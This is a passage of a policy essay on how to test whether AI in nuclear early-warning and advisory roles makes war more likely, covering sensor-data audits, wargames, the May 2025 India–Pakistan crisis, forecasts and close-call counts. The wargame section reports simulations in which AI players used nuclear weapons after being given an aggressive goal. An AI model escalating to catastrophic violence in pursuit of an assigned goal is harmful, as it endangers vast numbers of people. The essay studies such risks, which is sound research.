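Auditors could give the same archive of sensor data to two crews, one with an AI filter and one with the existing software. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at a state with an early-warning system, so the auditors would have to add simulated attacks. They would also need data from tense periods, when the filter may work less well.

Replaying old data would be much faster than comparing the systems in live use. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, 148 more serious ones and 5 threat assessments, according to Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*. If AI halved that rate of threat assessments, operators would have to run each system for about 14 years to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An effect would show up much sooner in the thousands of routine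 readings.

A filter that handles routine readings well could still fail on the rare alarms that matter most. On 9 November 1979, a nuclear exercise tape on a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced a false warning of attack. A filter that looked for implausible missile tracks might well have let the warning through, because exercise tapes are made to resemble real attacks. The audit should therefore include operator errors and computer faults as well as misleading sensor readings.

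*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a model that could turn audit results into an estimate of the chance of war. The model uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that would have to combine to cause a disaster, and treats false alarms as random events that occur at some average rate. Barrett and colleagues had to estimate that rate from public information. An audit could supply a better figure for the rate, but not for the chance that a president would act on an alarm.

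Auditors should look for benefits as carefully as for faults. An essay in War on the Rocks considers an AI adviser that could give leaders compelling evidence that an alert was false. If crews with AI rejected more false alarms, in both calm and tense periods, and still caught the simulated attacks, that would be strong evidence that this use of AI makes war less likely.

Only the forces that run warning systems have the archives, and publishing the details could help an enemy fool the sensors. A government could still publish the difference between the two crews. Perry World House points out that standards for testing commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to mention in an agreement than classified programmes. Rivals could therefore agree on how to run an audit without showing each other the results. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave only a 15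 per cent chance that all nuclear states would agree to review their own systems for possible accidents, or 30 per cent if someone spent $500 million persuading them.

### Wargames with AI advisers

The most direct way to measure the effect of AI advice is to give it to randomly chosen human teams in a simulated crisis. Two earlier games used random assignment but tested something else. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), varied what they told teams about the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games in 2023 with 29 experienced national security specialists, in which only one of two groups received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The groups' initial responses to the crisis did not differ significantly, but with about 15 players in each group, the games could reliably have detected only a very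 large effect, such as a rise from 20 to 75 per cent in the share choosing a given option.

Two other experiments did give people advice from software, though not in a full wargame. In *AI-nuclear integration*, 113 people faced a situation like Petrov's, in which an AI system reported a likely nuclear attack but the raw data suggested otherwise. The essay presents the results as evidence that people rely too heavily on such systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found less reason to worry about future officers. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were better than civilians of similar age and education at judging how far to trust the algorithm.

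The experiment shows that researchers can test military samples without access to secrets, although a cadet identifying a target is in a very different position from a president facing a nuclear warning, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more errors by over-relying on software when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Warning software would probably be right nearly all the time, so a good trial should let players see a long run of correct advice before the first mistake.

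A better wargame would put three groups of teams through the same crisis. One group would have an AI adviser, one a human adviser and one only the raw information, and in some games the advisers would be wrong. If AI advice raised the share of teams using nuclear weapons from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. With five people in a team, that means 3,000 players. Measuring how far the advice changed each player's estimate of the chance of attack would require fewer players, because every game would provide those estimates even if no team used nuclear weapons.

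The instructions given to the AI adviser could affect the result as much as the model itself. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe games they ran between AI players representing two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players avoided war until one state was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, after which they used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson admit that a few runs cannot show whether the goal explains why their results differed from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of one model, varying whether it has a set goal and whether it chooses moves from a menu. More runs make the result more precise but do not correct a bias in the model, so League and Dawson also want comparisons with human play.

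The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and private funders to pay for more experimental wargames on how AI influences people. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to these wargames than to the other military tests, because universities can run them with invented countries and commercial models. But senior leaders are much harder to recruit than cadets, and a realistic test would need the software and plans that armed forces use.

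### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In a real crisis, leaders have something to lose. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries fought for four days in May. The fighting quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. On the last night, India hit an air base near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the arsenal, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place.

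Records from that night could help test the premise that AI makes first use more likely. They would support it if they showed that software had misclassified the strike on the air base as an attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces, and that commanders had moved warheads in response. They would count against it if they showed that software had identified the incoming missiles as conventional and that this had reassured commanders. There is no public evidence that either happened. The ceasefire shows only that any errors did not lead to nuclear war.

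To learn how AI affected the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, researchers could follow individual reports through it, noting which ones had passed through AI software, who read them and what those people did next. This would be more useful than comparing the crisis with the one in 2019. That comparison cannot isolate AI's effect, because both countries acquired new drones and missiles in between and their politics also changed.

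The two governments hold most of these records and have strong reasons to keep them secret. They still disagree in public about how many aircraft each side lost. To determine AI's role, investigators would need the exact version of the software, its instructions and the data it received. These may disappear sooner than paper records, because routine updates could destroy them long before anyone declassifies them if armed forces do not save them automatically.

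### Forecasts conditional on adoption

Researchers can ask forecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe is if a state puts AI in its warning system, and how likely it is if the state does not. The difference is hard to interpret because frightened states may be more eager to adopt AI. A better question would describe two equally frightened states, where one adopts the software and the other loses it because the contractor goes bankrupt. If forecasters expected much more danger in the first state, that would support the premise that AI adds a lot to the risk.

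Such answers would still be opinions, and nobody could check them for decades. Kwong and colleagues point out that forecasters usually calibrate their judgement on past cases, and that there are hardly any of nuclear use. They cite an exercise from March 2022 in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

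Short-term forecasts would be easier to check. Researchers could ask forecasters whether, within a year, a government will report a false alarm, put its nuclear forces on alert or suspend an AI tool. Those who did well on these questions would deserve somewhat more trust on the larger one, although skill at predicting common events may not carry over to rare ones. Forecasters could also say in advance how much a given wargame or audit result would change their estimate of the risk. Their answers would help funders choose between tests and make it harder for anyone to explain away an unwelcome result.

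### What close calls can show

Close calls happen more often than nuclear wars, so they can partly substitute for the missing data. Williams and colleagues collected six published lists of them. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* covers 1956 to 1995, an average of one every two years. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais counted only three from 1945 to 2017, or one every 24 years, because he included only cases in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons. The other four lists average one every 2.5 to 3.8 years. None of the six defines a close call rigorously.

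Official counts depend on definitions too. American sources list 32 "Broken Arrows" (serious accidents involving nuclear weapons) between about 1950 and 1980, and none since. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser notes that many near misses are not on that list.

Estimating the probability of nuclear war from a count of near misses requires a guess about how often a near miss leads to war. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* assumes one disaster for every 100 near misses. At that rate, the Pugwash list implies a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year and Tertrais's list about 0.04 per cent. But the same ratio cannot be right for both lists, because Tertrais left out the less serious incidents, so each of his three cases was presumably more likely to end in war than a typical entry on the longer Pugwash list.

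Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for things that have never happened, puts the chance that the next close call ends in nuclear use at 1 in *n* + 2, where *n* is the number of close calls so far. That gives 1 in 22 for the Pugwash list and 1 in 5 for Tertrais's. Multiplying each chance by how often close calls occur on that list gives a yearly chance of nuclear use of about 2.3 and 0.8 per cent. The estimates now differ by less than a factor of three, but neither deserves much trust because they use only the number and frequency of the incidents.

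The same incident can also support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the focus is how far the error went or the fact that people stopped it. After the false warning of November 1979, American bomber and missile forces took alert measures, and Soviet leaders complained to Washington of "extreme danger." Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control, according to records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

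People disagree in a similar way about the whole nuclear age. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014) observes that people commonly see the decades since 1945 as a success, particularly in countries with nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* accepts that most incidents were not serious in themselves, but warns that failures are routine and wear down the safeguards.

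Knowing how many safeguards remained would help decide which reading fits a particular case. Suppose a false alarm must pass five independent checks to start a war, and each check fails one time in ten. If the second check stops the alarm, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would have passed that check and the remaining three. If only the last check stops it, the chance of war was 1 in 10. A list that counts each of these as one close call omits this thousandfold difference in risk.

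### A shared definition and incident reports

States could agree to count any false report of attack that changed the readiness of nuclear forces, however briefly. For each incident, they would record which safeguards failed, which remained, and whether AI caused the error, missed it or caught it. They would also need to record how long each system had been running, so that incident rates can be compared. For example, six incidents in 3,000 days with AI would be half the rate of four in 1,000 days without it.

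Studying accidents and near misses has made other fields safer. Bennett, in a chapter for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that this works best when incidents are frequent and few people want to cause harm. Nuclear close calls are much harder to study because governments have strong reasons to hide them and to hide how their warning and launch systems work. The Canadian Pugwash Group thinks many false alarms on both sides remain unreported or classified. Published lists of close calls contain mostly American and Russian cases, probably more because other countries are secretive than because their equipment is better.

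Governments sometimes have to admit an accident because a rival has already seen it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. India investigated and dismissed three officers but did not accept Pakistan's request for a joint inquiry. Governments might more readily accept a confidential exchange limited to the cause of an accident and the safeguard that failed, since neither side would have to reveal its launch procedures.

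The number of reported incidents could rise after a state adopted AI even if the danger did not. Software can log minor faults that officers used to ignore, and a new duty to report would raise the count by itself. A fair comparison would include only incidents serious enough that both the old and new systems would have recorded them.
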